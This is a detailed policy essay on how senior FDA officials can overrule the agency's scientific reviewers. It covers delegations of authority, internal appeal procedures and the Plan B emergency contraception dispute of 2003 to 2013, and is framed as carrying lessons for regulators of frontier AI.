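# Who can overrule the FDA's scientific reviewers: seven cases and what they imply for frontier AI regulators

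## Who decides at the FDA, and how a disagreement moves up

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. A company that wants to market a new drug sends the agency an application with its laboratory, manufacturing and clinical trial data. A team of career FDA scientists, including physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists, reviews the data and recommends a decision. An official above the team makes the decision and can depart from the recommendation, as can officials further up, as far as the health secretary. An override is a decision by a higher official that departs from the recommendation of the reviewers or officials below.

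Senior FDA officials have approved products that reviewers wanted to refuse, and have refused or restricted products that reviewers wanted to approve. Between 2003 and 2026, reviewers or advisers were overruled or came under pressure over the emergency contraceptive Plan B, the muscular dystrophy treatments eteplirsen and Elevidys, hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma for COVID-19, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the COVID-19 vaccines and the diabetes drug Tzield. Some proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would let a public body license or block a model on the advice of its technical staff. Such a body would need rules for handling disagreements between its leaders and its staff, as the FDA has had since the 1970s.

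### From Congress to the person who signs

Congress gave the power to approve drugs to the secretary of health and human services, a member of the president's cabinet, who delegates it to the FDA's head, the commissioner. In its policy guide on delegations, the FDA (2011) traces its regulatory powers to acts of Congress, executive orders and regulations, and explains that most of them are either delegated to the commissioner by the secretary or belong to the commissioner directly. The main grant is in the FDA's *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs* (2023), where the secretary delegates the functions that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act vests in the secretary and lets the commissioner delegate them further unless a specific prohibition applies.

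The FDA commissioner delegates most powers to the product centers. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines and gene therapies. Each center has a director who oversees offices and the divisions within them, which in CDER mostly follow disease areas. The FDA delegates powers by topic, and its index of delegations has separate entries for approving new drug applications, issuing notices of proposals to refuse or withdraw approval, and licensing biological products. The person with the delegated power to sign a decision has signatory authority and makes the decision by signing it.

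The FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026) is the current delegation of authority for drugs. It allows the officials it lists to perform all of the commissioner's functions in approving applications for drugs within their jurisdiction. Who signs usually depends on how new the drug is. The director of a review office signs for a new molecular entity, which is a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. A division director signs for most supplements, which are requests to change a drug already on the market, such as its dose, its label or the diseases it treats. Before either of them signs, staff circulate an action package through the review team and up to the signatory. The FDA (2016) provides for a separate written review by an office director or deputy only "when applicable". Most drug decisions therefore never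 reach the center director or the commissioner.

A decision can still reach the commissioner's office whenever a senior official wants it to. In the FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers* (2025), the commissioner delegates powers under dozens of separate guides but "may continue to exercise all delegated authority" in them. Seven other officials may perform every function that the commissioner can delegate, including the principal deputy commissioner, the chief of staff, the chief medical officer and the chief scientist. Any of them therefore has the formal authority to approve a drug.

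Emergency decisions start at a much higher level. The same redelegations give the power to grant or deny an emergency use authorization (defined below) to the directors and deputy directors of CDER, CBER and the device center, the director of the veterinary center, and the chief scientist. The commissioner and the other officials who hold all of the commissioner's delegable powers may also grant or deny one. None of the officials named may pass the power down. Office and division directors do not have it, so the managers closest to the data can advise and object but cannot make the decision.

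### What the signature can do

Four kinds of decision recur in the disputes, and each sets a different standard for the evidence.

To approve a drug, the ordinary route to market, the FDA must find that it is safe for the use on its label and that there is "substantial evidence" of its effectiveness, which the law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. For decades that usually meant two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence. The equivalent for a vaccine or gene therapy is a license, which requires the product to be safe, pure and potent. The FDA takes potency to include effectiveness.

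Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious conditions. It lets the company rely on a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory or imaging measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood or the shrinkage of a tumor, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The surrogate has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. If those trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Much of the trouble in later cases comes from the phrase "reasonably likely". A reviewer and a center director can agree on every number in an application and still disagree about whether a change in a protein level is reasonably likely to help patients walk or remember.

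An emergency use authorization (EUA) is temporary permission to use an unapproved product, or to use an approved product in an unapproved way. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorizations. The FDA then asks whether the product "may be effective", whether its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and whether an adequate approved alternative is available. The first test is far easier to pass than the standard for approval and leaves more room for judgment.

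When the FDA turns down an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The refusal is rarely final. The company may fix the deficiencies and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing.

Before any of these decisions, the FDA may consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses a product in public and often votes on it. Consultation is usually optional, but for a drug with a new active ingredient the agency must either take the application to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not. A sentence or two of explanation is enough. The vote never binds the agency, because FDA regulations give the commissioner sole discretion over what to do with it. The agency also controls the panels. Under the 2025 redelegations, the FDA's chief scientist and the director of its advisory committee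 staff may establish, recharter and terminate committees, appoint their members, approve conflict-of-interest waivers and, in some cases, choose temporary voting members. A committee's influence comes from publicity, because people who watched a ten-to-one vote can see when officials go against it.

### Supervisory review and the file

Two regulations in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) govern disagreements inside the agency. The first, 21 CFR 10.75, makes any decision by an FDA employee other than the commissioner open to review by that employee's supervisor. According to the FDA's *Requests for Review Under 21 CFR § 10.75* (2016), a review can begin when the employee or an interested outsider, such as the company, requests it, when a delegation of authority calls for it, or when the supervisor decides to start one.

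Review can move up level by level to the center director and, once the center director has decided, to the commissioner's office. Under the regulation, center directors and the commissioner's office can take up a matter if lower levels cannot resolve it, if it raises policy that needs management's attention, if unusual circumstances call for immediate review in the public interest, or if a delegation requires review. The policy ground is broad. The supervisor decides how deep the review goes and may read the file, talk to the employee or do both. The FDA described supervisory review as discretionary when it issued the rule and its predecessor in the 1970s, and it still quotes those passages.

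The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Internal agency review of decisions*, sets one firm limit by requiring internal review to be based on the information in the administrative file, the official written record of how the agency reached a decision. If an outsider brings new information, the matter returns to the level that should have seen it first. A superior may therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the reviewers, but is supposed to use the same evidence.

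The second regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, sets out what that file must contain. The device center quotes it at length in the FDA's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for Resolution of Internal Differences of Opinion*. The file must hold the documents behind the decision, including reviews, memoranda, consultants' opinions and minutes of meetings. It must also hold the recommendations and decisions of the individual employees who handled the matter, including supervisors, and "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution." Any employee who has worked on a matter may write down individual views in a memorandum and put it in the file. A further paragraph, in FindLaw's *Documentation of significant decisions in administrative file*, lets these employees keep access to the file afterwards, as long as reading it does not interfere with their current work.

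Neither regulation makes an override hard to carry out, but both create a written record, and outsiders can often see part of it. Under a 2007 amendment to the drug law, the FDA must publish the action package for a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it, including a summary of disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. So when an official overrules reviewers to approve a new drug, the public can usually read the record. The amendment doesn't require this when the FDA refuses a drug, which helps explain why the public record is much fuller for some of the cases than for others.

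### Equal Voice: how CDER handles a dispute

Each center has its own procedure that builds on the two regulations. The FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), number 4151.8 in CDER's Manual of Policies and Procedures (MAPP), sets out the most detailed one. CDER first issued it in 2010, merged two older dispute procedures into it in 2022, and revised it again in August 2025. The only reason the center recorded for the last revision was compliance with Executive Order 14151, the January 2025 order against diversity programs in government.

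The central idea is alignment, which the FDA defines as general support for a decision and distinguishes from agreement. A statistician who would have refused a drug can still align with its approval if satisfied that the decision-maker considered every view and weighed the options on the evidence. Staff first establish who the decision-maker is. That person hears from every relevant discipline and may give some more weight than others. A decision-maker who rejects a discipline's view must explain why and give those who held it enough notice to take the matter higher. Managers may not press staff to change their opinions to reach alignment. At the end, the decision-maker writes a memorandum for the administrative file covering the main issues, the reasoning and how any disagreements were handled.

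If alignment fails, the center wants people to keep talking informally, at the lowest level that can settle the matter. An employee may still start a formal appeal at any time if he or she believes that a pending decision, or a failure to act, will harm the agency's mission to protect public health. Every formal appeal begins with a signed and dated dispute statement, which sets out what the employee disagrees with, what should change and why. The statement must stick to the factual, regulatory and policy issues, with no defamatory remarks, undocumented charges or complaints about personnel. The employee lists who will receive it and sends it to the administrative file, with copies to supervisors and other relevant staff. Once it is filed, nobody may alter or remove it.

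An appeal's author must also confirm that it contains no new information and that the original decision-maker had the chance to see everything it relies on. CDER treats a new analysis of old data as new information. If a statistician who disagrees with an approval reanalyzes the trial data by another method and finds that the effect disappears, the statistician must take that result to the official who made the decision before using it in an appeal. The rule is reasonable, because no one should lose an appeal over evidence they never saw, but late in a review this step can take time that a dissenter does not have.

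An appeal then takes one of three routes. Procedure A is for disputes within a single management chain, as when a reviewer disagrees with a division director. The statement goes to the manager one level above the decision-maker. That manager reviews it, decides, and writes a memorandum for the file. Procedure B is for disputes between chains, such as between a clinical division and the statistics office. The manager one level above the decision-maker again decides, but should first bring in counterparts of equal rank from the other disciplines. Under both procedures, an employee who still disagrees may keep appealing one level at a time, up to the center director. Neither procedure has specific deadlines, only a general instruction to act promptly.

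The official who decides a formal appeal should also become the signatory authority on the underlying decision. Suppose a division director plans to approve a supplement, but an office director upholds a reviewer's objection and reverses the division director. The office director then signs the letter, so the division director does not have to sign a decision he or she thinks is wrong, and the letter carries the name of the person who changed the outcome. This rule is worded as a recommendation and applies to appeals. When a superior steps in without an appeal, the delegations of authority determine who may sign.

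The manual also commits the center to protecting employees "from retaliation in any form" for stating a differing professional opinion, and makes everyone in the management chain responsible for that protection. It sets no penalty for managers who retaliate and provides no separate office to investigate complaints, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to turn to general federal law, such as the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Formal dissenters must sign their statements, and copies go to their supervisors. At the device center, by contrast, an employee who is reluctant to approach management can first talk to the center's ombudsman, an official who helps settle disputes, and that conversation can stay confidential.

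### Procedure C as a timetable

Procedure C lets an employee take an urgent dispute directly to the center director. CDER reserves it for cases where the employee expects a significant negative impact on the agency's mission to protect public health and Procedures A and B are unlikely to settle the dispute in time. A decision can qualify if it goes against the law, the data or precedent without adequate justification, or if it sets a damaging precedent. Besides the usual dispute statement, the employee describes the disagreement, the likely harm and the reason for skipping the other procedures, and may name at least three FDA staff members with the right expertise to sit on a panel.

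The package goes to the center's ombudsman, and from then on the steps have deadlines in business days:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the appeal for filing | Ombudsman, in consultation with the center director | 5 days | 5 days |
| Appoint a panel | Center director picks a chair within 2 days; the chair picks the members | 5 days | 10 days |
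| Review the dispute and write a recommendation | Panel, usually with at least two or three members | 35 days | 45 days |
| Decide, and write a memorandum | Center director or a designee | 5 days | 50 days |

A full run of Procedure C takes 50 business days, or ten weeks. The FDA aims to finish a priority review, the faster track for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatment, in six months, or about 26 weeks. (For a new molecular entity, the six months begin after a 60-day filing period.) The procedure would therefore take up nearly two-fifths of the review, and an employee who filed after about week 16 could not expect an answer before the target date. A dispute over the final recommendation is likely to start later than that, because reviewers have to finish their analyses before they know that they disagree.

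The center director can shorten the panel's 35 days or decide that the dispute justifies changing the review plan, even if that means missing the target date. The director also advises the ombudsman on whether the appeal is serious enough to file, picks the panel's chair and can reject the panel's recommendation. The employee can influence only one seat on the panel, which the chair fills from the employee's list. Procedure C brings a dissent to the center director quickly, with an expert opinion attached. It does little for an employee who disagrees with the director, and the employee cannot use it once the director or a designee has ruled on the matter.

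CBER's appeals process has no equivalent panel. Under the FDA's *Resolution of Differences in Scientific Judgement in the Review Process* (2009), an employee fills in a form that goes to one supervisor after another, typically the branch or laboratory chief, the division director, the office director and then the center director. Each supervisor below the center director has 21 calendar days to answer in writing, point by point, and the employee has a week to appeal each answer. The ombudsman then has up to 14 days to check the package, and the center director has up to 30 to decide. If everyone used the full time allowed, the process would take 128 days from the branch chief to the center director's decision. An employee who can show clear and persuasive evidence of a serious and imminent risk to public health may start with the office director and go straight from there to the center director.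 The procedure does not cover disputes that challenge an established policy of the center, the agency or the department. It also has no counterpart to CDER's rule that the person who decides an appeal should sign the result.

### The last step: a check on process

Staff Manual Guide 9010.1 (FDA 2009, amended in 2019 and 2021) lets employees appeal to the commissioner's office when their center has failed to settle a scientific dispute. The center director must first have issued a written decision. The employee then has 10 days to submit the case, with a history of the dispute, an assessment of the possible harm to public health and the remedy sought.

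The case goes to the Agency Scientific Dispute Process Review Board. The chief scientist chairs it, and its other members are the center and agency ombudsmen and representatives of the offices of the chief scientist and of scientific integrity. Members from the center in dispute step aside. The guide has no similar rule for a chief scientist who signed the contested decision, which can happen with an EUA. The board can interview the people involved and consult experts. It has to determine whether the center followed its own procedures, whether it considered all the relevant evidence, and whether the employee had a chance to raise the concern at every appropriate level, including with the center director.

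If the answers are all yes, the center's decision stands and the appeal ends. If any answer is no, the chief scientist recommends that the commissioner return the case to the center, and attaches any minority opinions from the board. The commissioner may then send the case back to the center director for corrective action, which in practice means that the official who made the disputed decision makes it again, with better procedure. The board should finish within 60 calendar days, and the commissioner should decide within 90.

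The board does not ask whether the reviewer was right about the drug. It comes closest when it asks whether the center considered all the relevant evidence, because it must then form some view of which evidence was relevant. But if a center director considers a reviewer's whole argument and rejects it for a poor reason, the guide gives the board no ground for sending the case back. The guide is worded a little loosely on this point. In one sentence, the commissioner makes a final decision "about the issue under dispute", but the detailed provisions limit that decision to procedure, evidence and the opportunity to be heard. A commissioner who wanted to settle the scientific question could still do so, using the powers that the commissioner keeps under every delegation.

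The timeline also puts the employee at a disadvantage. Ten weeks for Procedure C, 10 days to file and 90 days at the agency level add up to about 170 days, nearly as long as a six-month priority review. Meanwhile, the FDA continues its work on the application and makes its final decision as usual. It pauses only if the center director finds both that the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and that waiting would not harm public health. The official whose judgment is being challenged therefore decides whether to wait for the appeal, and a drug can reach pharmacies before the board finishes its review.

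Companies can get a fuller review than the FDA's own scientists can. When a sponsor (the company behind an application) appeals within CBER, the FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution Process* (2023) has a senior official agree or disagree with the appeal itself, normally within 30 days. If the office director was already substantially involved in the decision, the appeal goes to the next level up. The official may also take the question to an advisory committee, which sponsors have been able to request for scientific controversies since the FDA's *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Internal Review of Decisions* (1998). A sponsor who loses at the center can ask the commissioner's office for supervisory review. The FDA can decline to hear the case, and aims to say within 60 days whether it will. If it does hear the case, it aims to decide within 180 days. The chief scientist usually reviews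 a center director's decision and can call on experts from across the agency. On these appeals the chief scientist decides the merits, whereas for the FDA's own scientists the same official checks procedure.

A supervisor may reopen the substance of a subordinate's decision on his or her own initiative, in as much depth as he or she chooses, without a dispute statement. Supervisors have this power because Congress entrusted these decisions to the secretary, and the officials who make them hold delegated authority that reviewers do not have. Under the device center's procedure, appointment to a management position "conveys the authority to make certain regulatory decisions", which managers generally base on their subordinates' recommendations. If a review team could veto its center director on the science, people whom neither the president nor the Senate chose would have the last word.

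A reviewer who disagrees with a division director has several higher levels of management who can reconsider the evidence, but a reviewer or office director who disagrees with the center director has no further right to a ruling on the science, only to a check on whether the process was followed. The FDA officials who opposed approving eteplirsen were in this position in 2016. Theirs is the only dispute whose whole path through the agency is on the public record.

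## Plan B, 2003–2013: the health secretary overrules the commissioner

The dispute over Plan B began thirteen years before the one over eteplirsen and went further, beyond the commissioner to the health secretary and then to a federal judge. Plan B is an emergency contraceptive, two pills of the synthetic hormone levonorgestrel that a woman takes after unprotected sex to prevent pregnancy. It works best within 24 hours and may still work within 72. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In 2004 and again in 2011, officials overruled the FDA's reviewers and refused to let women and girls of all ages buy it without a prescription.

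A company that wants to move a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale has to show that people can use it safely and effectively by following the label, without a doctor's help. The evidence usually comes from label-comprehension studies, which test whether people understand the proposed label, and actual-use studies, in which people get the drug much as they would in a shop and researchers record whether they take it correctly.

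### The refusal of May 2004

Women's Capital Corporation, which then owned Plan B, applied in April 2003 to sell it over the counter with no age limit. (Barr Pharmaceuticals bought the marketing rights in February 2004.) Much of the inside account of what followed comes from *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. On December 16, 2003, two FDA advisory committees met jointly and voted 23 to 4 in favor of the change. They also voted 27 to 1 that the results of the company's actual-use study applied to likely buyers in general, including adolescents. Only 29 of the study's 585 participants were aged 14 to 16, and none was younger, but 82 percent of those aged 16 or under took the second pill on time, compared with 78 percent of the older participants.

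Plan B would have been the first drug of its class sold over the counter, so two review offices shared the application, and both directors would normally have signed the decision. On January 15, 2004, before their staff had finished the reviews, CDER's acting director, Steven Galson, told them that the commissioner's office recommended refusal and that the decision would come from above their level. The staff replied that more data on adolescents existed, and collected five studies in which researchers had given women emergency contraceptives in advance. In one, with 2,090 participants aged 15 to 24, unprotected sex became less common and sexually transmitted infections did not increase. When the staff presented the studies in February, the commissioner, Mark McClellan, doubted that they had enough statistical power to show differences between adults and adolescents. He told CDER to work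 with the company on a plan to limit sales by age.

Both office directors recommended approval without an age limit, and so did John Jenkins, who headed the Office of New Drugs one level above them. In his memorandum of April 22, Jenkins argued that the small number of adolescents in the company's studies probably reflected their share of the women who would seek the drug. He saw no sign in the data that adolescents understood the label less well than older women, and he noted that the FDA had long applied findings from one age group to another. On May 6, Galson overrode all of them and signed a not-approvable letter, the forerunner of today's complete response letter.

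Galson accepted extrapolation from older to younger adolescents in general, but not for behavior. He wrote that girls aged 10 to 13 act on impulse without understanding why and that those aged 14 to 16 are only beginning to learn to control their impulses, so data on older adolescents could not show how younger ones would behave. He set aside the five extra studies because they either drew on special populations or gave participants more instruction than a shopper would get. The company could submit data on girls under 16 or a workable plan to sell the drug over the counter only to those 16 and older. He also wrote that judgments about whether teenage sex is proper lay outside drug approval and that he had not considered them.

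Galson had some support inside the agency. The director of its Office of Pediatric Therapeutics thought younger adolescents needed a separate analysis, and an otherwise favorable reviewer called the adolescent sample too small to assess risky behavior. The timing is harder to defend, because Galson was still working on his main argument months after he had all but settled on the result. He told GAO that he had been "90 percent sure" of a refusal as early as January. On May 2, four days before he signed, he was still asking the pediatrics director for language on cognitive development to support the decision.

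### What the investigators found unusual

GAO compared Plan B with the 67 other applications for over-the-counter sale that the FDA decided from 1994 through 2004. Advisory committees considered 23 of the 68, and Plan B was the only one the FDA rejected after a favorable committee vote. The agency sent companies 94 letters announcing decisions on these applications, and the Plan B refusal was the only one a center director signed.

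The investigators called four aspects of the review unusual. The officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and did not sign. Senior management was more involved than in other applications of this kind. Officials gave conflicting accounts of when the agency had made its decision. Finally, Galson acknowledged that the rationale was new, because the FDA had never before refused over-the-counter sale on the grounds of adolescents' cognitive development.

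Close colleagues gave conflicting accounts. Jenkins and his deputy, Sandra Kweder, whom Pink Sheet (2005) named, said that Galson and Janet Woodcock, the acting deputy commissioner for operations, had told them of the coming refusal months before the reviews were complete. Jenkins and Kweder also understood that the direction came from the commissioner's office. Galson and Woodcock denied saying this. Woodcock later signed the FDA's formal reply to the investigators, in which the agency argued that no decision exists until an official documents it in a letter to the company, and that center directors regularly take part in controversial cases.

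The FDA also replied that every over-the-counter review considers behavior. Reviewers do ask whether buyers will misuse a drug or put off seeing a doctor. But according to the officials who opposed the refusal, reviewers start with a person who already needs the drug and do not ask how the need arose. Galson, however, was asking whether easier access would lead young girls to have riskier sex.

GAO concluded that the FDA had followed its general procedures, and it did not accuse Galson of breaking a rule. Its investigators examined communications within the FDA and between the FDA and the company, but they did not look for a political cause or examine communications between FDA officials and the rest of the executive branch. The courts later considered whether the White House had played a part.

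### A resignation and the first ruling

In July 2004, Barr asked again, this time for over-the-counter sale only to women 16 and older. The FDA missed its January 2005 deadline. In August 2005, Commissioner Lester Crawford postponed the decision again and asked the public whether the agency needed a new regulation before one drug could be sold under different rules to buyers of different ages. Susan Wood, the assistant commissioner for women's health, resigned within days. She said she could not keep serving when the agency's leaders had overruled the evidence and the recommendation of its professional staff.

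The FDA received about 47,000 comments, hired a company to summarize them and concluded that it did not need a regulation after all. In the summer of 2006 it announced that it could approve sales to women 18 and over within weeks. The announcement came one day before a Senate committee hearing on Andrew von Eschenbach's nomination as commissioner. The FDA approved the change that August, and pharmacies had to keep the drug behind the counter and check buyers' ages.

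Organizations and individuals concerned with women's health had already sued in January 2005 over a citizen petition, a formal request that any member of the public may make to the agency. The petitioners had been asking since 2001 for over-the-counter sale at every age. Judge Edward Korman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled in their favor in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009).

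Four years later, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Korman summarized what had persuaded him. He had found evidence that the Bush White House influenced the FDA through the commissioner's office. The agency had also rejected an advisory committee's advice on an over-the-counter application for the first time in ten years, and departed from its usual practice on extrapolation without a good reason. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which represented the plaintiffs, quotes his 2009 finding that the FDA "acted in bad faith and in response to political pressure" and his criticism of its "repeated and unreasonable delays" in its account of the decision, *Tummino v. von Eschenbach*.

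The finding of bad faith mattered because judges usually defer to agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court may strike down a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or departed irrationally from its own settled policy. Proof that officials acted in bad faith generally meets that test. A strong showing of bad faith can also allow the judge to consider evidence outside the administrative record.

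Korman set aside the FDA's denial of the petition, sent the petition back to the agency and ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy the drug without a prescription, because the evidence for 18-year-olds applied equally to them. The FDA later conceded that this was consistent with its 2005 scientific findings. The plaintiffs had wanted him to lift the age limit altogether, arguing that the agency could not be trusted to weigh the evidence fairly. Korman declined because a new president had nominated new leaders for the FDA and because Congress had given the decision to the agency.

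### The directive of December 7, 2011

By then Teva had bought Barr and was selling Plan B One-Step, a single pill with the same total dose. In February 2011, Teva applied to sell it over the counter with no age limit and submitted better data on young adolescents. Half the participants in its label-comprehension study were aged 12 to 14. Between 83 and 96 percent of all participants understood each of the six main points on the label, such as taking the pill as soon as possible and not relying on it as regular birth control. The 12- to 14-year-olds did worse than the 15- to 17-year-olds on some points, but never by more than 10 percentage points.

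The FDA had first told Teva to enroll a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13 in the actual-use study. Over two years, very few girls of that age came to the clinics for emergency contraception, and the agency dropped the quota. Lisa Mathis, an associate director in the Office of New Drugs, reasoned that 11- to 13-year-olds would be similar enough to 14-year-olds that the older girls' data could support use by the younger ones. The FDA prepared to approve the application.

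On December 7, 2011, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, to refuse the application to sell Plan B One-Step without a prescription to all ages. Both published statements that day. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, Hamburg (2011) reported that the FDA's drug center, CDER, had found the product safe and effective in adolescent girls. CDER had also concluded that these girls understood it was not for routine use and gave no protection against sexually transmitted infections, and that they could use it properly without a health care provider. Hamburg had reviewed the data herself and agreed that the FDA should approve nonprescription sale to "all females of child-bearing potential". Her statement also disclosed that the secretary disagreed and had directed her to refuse.

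In *A Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary*, Sebelius accepted that the drug was safe and effective with appropriate use but objected that the studies did not cover every age at which girls could buy it. She wrote to Hamburg that about 10 percent of girls can become pregnant by age 11.1 and that they differ significantly from older adolescents in cognition and behavior. In the part of the statement that SCVNews reprinted, she concluded that the data did not support sale to all girls 16 and younger unless they first talked to a health care professional. She therefore told the FDA to send Teva a complete response letter, and the prescription requirement for girls under 17 stayed in place.

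President Obama endorsed the decision the next day and presented it as hers. He said Sebelius could not be confident that a girl of 10 or 11 should be able to buy, "alongside bubble gum or batteries", a medication that could have an adverse effect if she did not use it properly. This went beyond what Sebelius had written. As Korman later noted, she had not claimed that misuse would harm the youngest girls or mentioned 10-year-olds.

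In 2004 the agency's leaders had presented the refusal as the FDA's own judgment, and outsiders learned how it came about only through a congressional investigation and a lawsuit. In 2011 the commissioner made her disagreement public within hours. Observers called the secretary's action unprecedented because, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Korman, no cabinet member had ever publicly overruled an FDA determination, though secretaries and presidents' aides may well have pressed the agency in private.

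### Whether the secretary had the power

Sebelius based her authority on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which makes the secretary responsible, "through the Commissioner", for executing the law. On one reading, the commissioner acts on the secretary's behalf, and a secretary who can delegate a decision can also direct it. Korman instead reasoned that if the secretary must act through the commissioner, she could not deny an application on her own and should not overrule the FDA without good reason.

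He found further support in the document that delegates the secretary's authority to the commissioner. In it the secretary kept a right to approve some regulations but reserved no right to intervene in decisions on over-the-counter drugs. The government's lawyers had not told him about this document, and he learned of it from a declaration by Mary Pendergast, a former FDA official. He also relied on a 1988 law that made the commissioner a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation. He argued that since then the commissioner has not been the secretary's subordinate, and only the president can remove her. If Hamburg had refused the order, Obama would have had to dismiss her or overrule Sebelius.

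The case left open whether the secretary could legally overrule the commissioner. Korman wrote only that it was "hardly clear" that she had the power, and he based his decision on her unreasonable use of it. The statute still names her as the responsible official, and his argument from the delegation assumes that a superior who delegates a power without reserving it cannot take it back in a particular case. The government later dropped its appeal, so no higher court ruled on the point.

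### The ruling of April 2013

Teva did not challenge the refusal in court, and Korman could not reverse it directly. But five days after the secretary's order, the FDA also denied the citizen petition, which had been pending for almost three years since he returned it to the agency. He could review that denial, and he treated the two decisions as linked because, once the secretary had refused Teva for lack of data on the youngest girls, the FDA could not grant a petition that lacked the same data.

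In his opinion of April 5, 2013, he called the secretary's motive "obviously political". His evidence for this was weaker than in 2009. He cited the approaching election, press reports, an editorial by three medical scientists and the fact that Sebelius had filed no affidavit explaining herself. His case against her reasons was much stronger, and he made clear that it did not depend on her motive.

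The clearest problem was that Sebelius faulted Teva for lacking data that the FDA had told the company it did not need to provide. The government's lawyers answered that she had not been at the meeting where the agency waived the requirement and that she disagreed with the waiver, but they avoided saying whether she had known of it. Korman also noted that her doubts about the youngest girls could not explain a refusal that covered girls of 13 to 16. The lawyers replied that Teva had asked for approval for all ages or none. But FDA regulations allow the commissioner to propose a narrower change on the agency's own initiative, and the FDA had twice before invited Plan B's manufacturer to apply for a different age limit.

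He then turned to how few girls were at issue. The United States had fewer than two million 11-year-old girls, about a tenth of whom could become pregnant, and fewer than 3 percent of girls under 13 were sexually active. Multiplying those figures gives at most about 6,000 girls, if girls who mature early are no more likely than others to be sexually active. To keep the pill from this group, the government was requiring every woman to find an open pharmacy and show identification. In a 2012 study, researchers posing as 17-year-olds phoned 943 pharmacies, and in 19 percent of the calls staff wrongly told them they were too young to get the drug at all.

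The letter denying the petition counted as further evidence of bad faith. Woodcock, who was running CDER again, had signed the ten-page letter. It told the petitioners that the agency needed studies like Teva's before it could approve sales to younger girls, although the secretary had just made the agency refuse Teva, which had submitted those studies. The letter also left out a study by Miriam Cremer and colleagues, who had tested more than 1,000 adolescents aged 12 to 17 on a two-pill label and found that they understood it as well as adults. The FDA had found and considered this study, but its lawyers admitted this only when Korman asked.

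The government also argued that the court should defer to the decision as the work of an expert scientific agency. Korman refused because the secretary, who had no special expertise in the field, had made the decision against the FDA's own judgment.

This time the judge ordered the FDA to grant the petition instead of sending the matter back, according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013). The order required the agency to make levonorgestrel-based emergency contraceptives available without a prescription, an age limit or any restriction on where shops could sell them. On April 30 the FDA approved a narrower application from Teva, covering girls of 15 and older. Teva had submitted that application in 2012, according to Gaffney's *FDA Approves Plan B for Additional Ages after Teva Provides New Data* (2013).

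The government appealed and asked Korman to suspend his order in the meantime. He replied that the new approval looked like a "sweetheart agreement" with Teva and that further proceedings at the agency would achieve nothing, as quoted in RAPS's *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal* (2013). He blamed the secretary, writing, "The FDA is not the problem." The government announced on June 10 that it would drop the appeal, according to Jurist's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013). Korman accepted its plan for complying with his order, and on June 20 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for sale without a prescription at any age. RAPS's *One Step, Step One* (2013) notes that the FDA had been ready to make this decision eighteen months earlier.

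### Elections and evidence

One defence of Sebelius is that an elected government should decide such questions. Unlike the reviewers, she answered to a president whom voters could remove. Whether an 11-year-old should be able to buy a contraceptive without an adult knowing is partly a question about parents and children, which no label study can settle. Jenkins recognized this in 2004 when he wrote that some people's concerns came from their views on the morality of adolescent sex and the role of parents.

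But Galson expressly disclaimed those grounds, and Sebelius said instead that the data were insufficient. They had a legal reason to avoid those grounds because, as Korman explained, over-the-counter sale depends solely on whether consumers can use the drug safely and effectively. If Sebelius had openly relied on parental authority, she would have given a court reason to strike the decision down for considering something Congress had not made relevant. Her scientific reason could be checked against the studies, and it did not hold up well.

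A narrower defence of Sebelius's decision is more persuasive. How much evidence to require is a policy choice, and scientists have no special claim to make it. Sebelius could have accepted every number in CDER's review and still wanted direct proof about the youngest girls. Some of her wording suggests this, such as her complaint that the data did not "conclusively establish" the case for all ages. But to hold one drug to that standard, she needed to explain why it differed from others, and her memorandum did not. The FDA let shops sell the diet pill Alli with a label restricting it to adults, although its reviewer thought that 12- to 17-year-olds needed medical supervision to use it. About 12 percent of Americans over 16 cannot reliably follow a document such as a prescription label, and the agency does not keep drugs off the shelves because of that.

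An administration that wanted an age limit on Plan B for reasons other than safety could also have asked Congress to pass a law. Congress used legislation to restrict sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of illegal methamphetamine, by requiring pharmacies to keep them in a secure place and check buyers' identification.

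## Eteplirsen, 2016: a center director overrules her reviewers and the commissioner lets it stand

The next override favored approval and was decided within the FDA. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, still the director of CDER, decided to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy from the Massachusetts company Sarepta Therapeutics, although the reviewers and every manager between them and her wanted to refuse it. John Jenkins, who still headed the Office of New Drugs, was overruled again, as he had been by the agency's leaders on Plan B in 2004. This time one of his subordinates, the office director Ellis Unger, appealed to the commissioner, and the FDA published the documents from the dispute.

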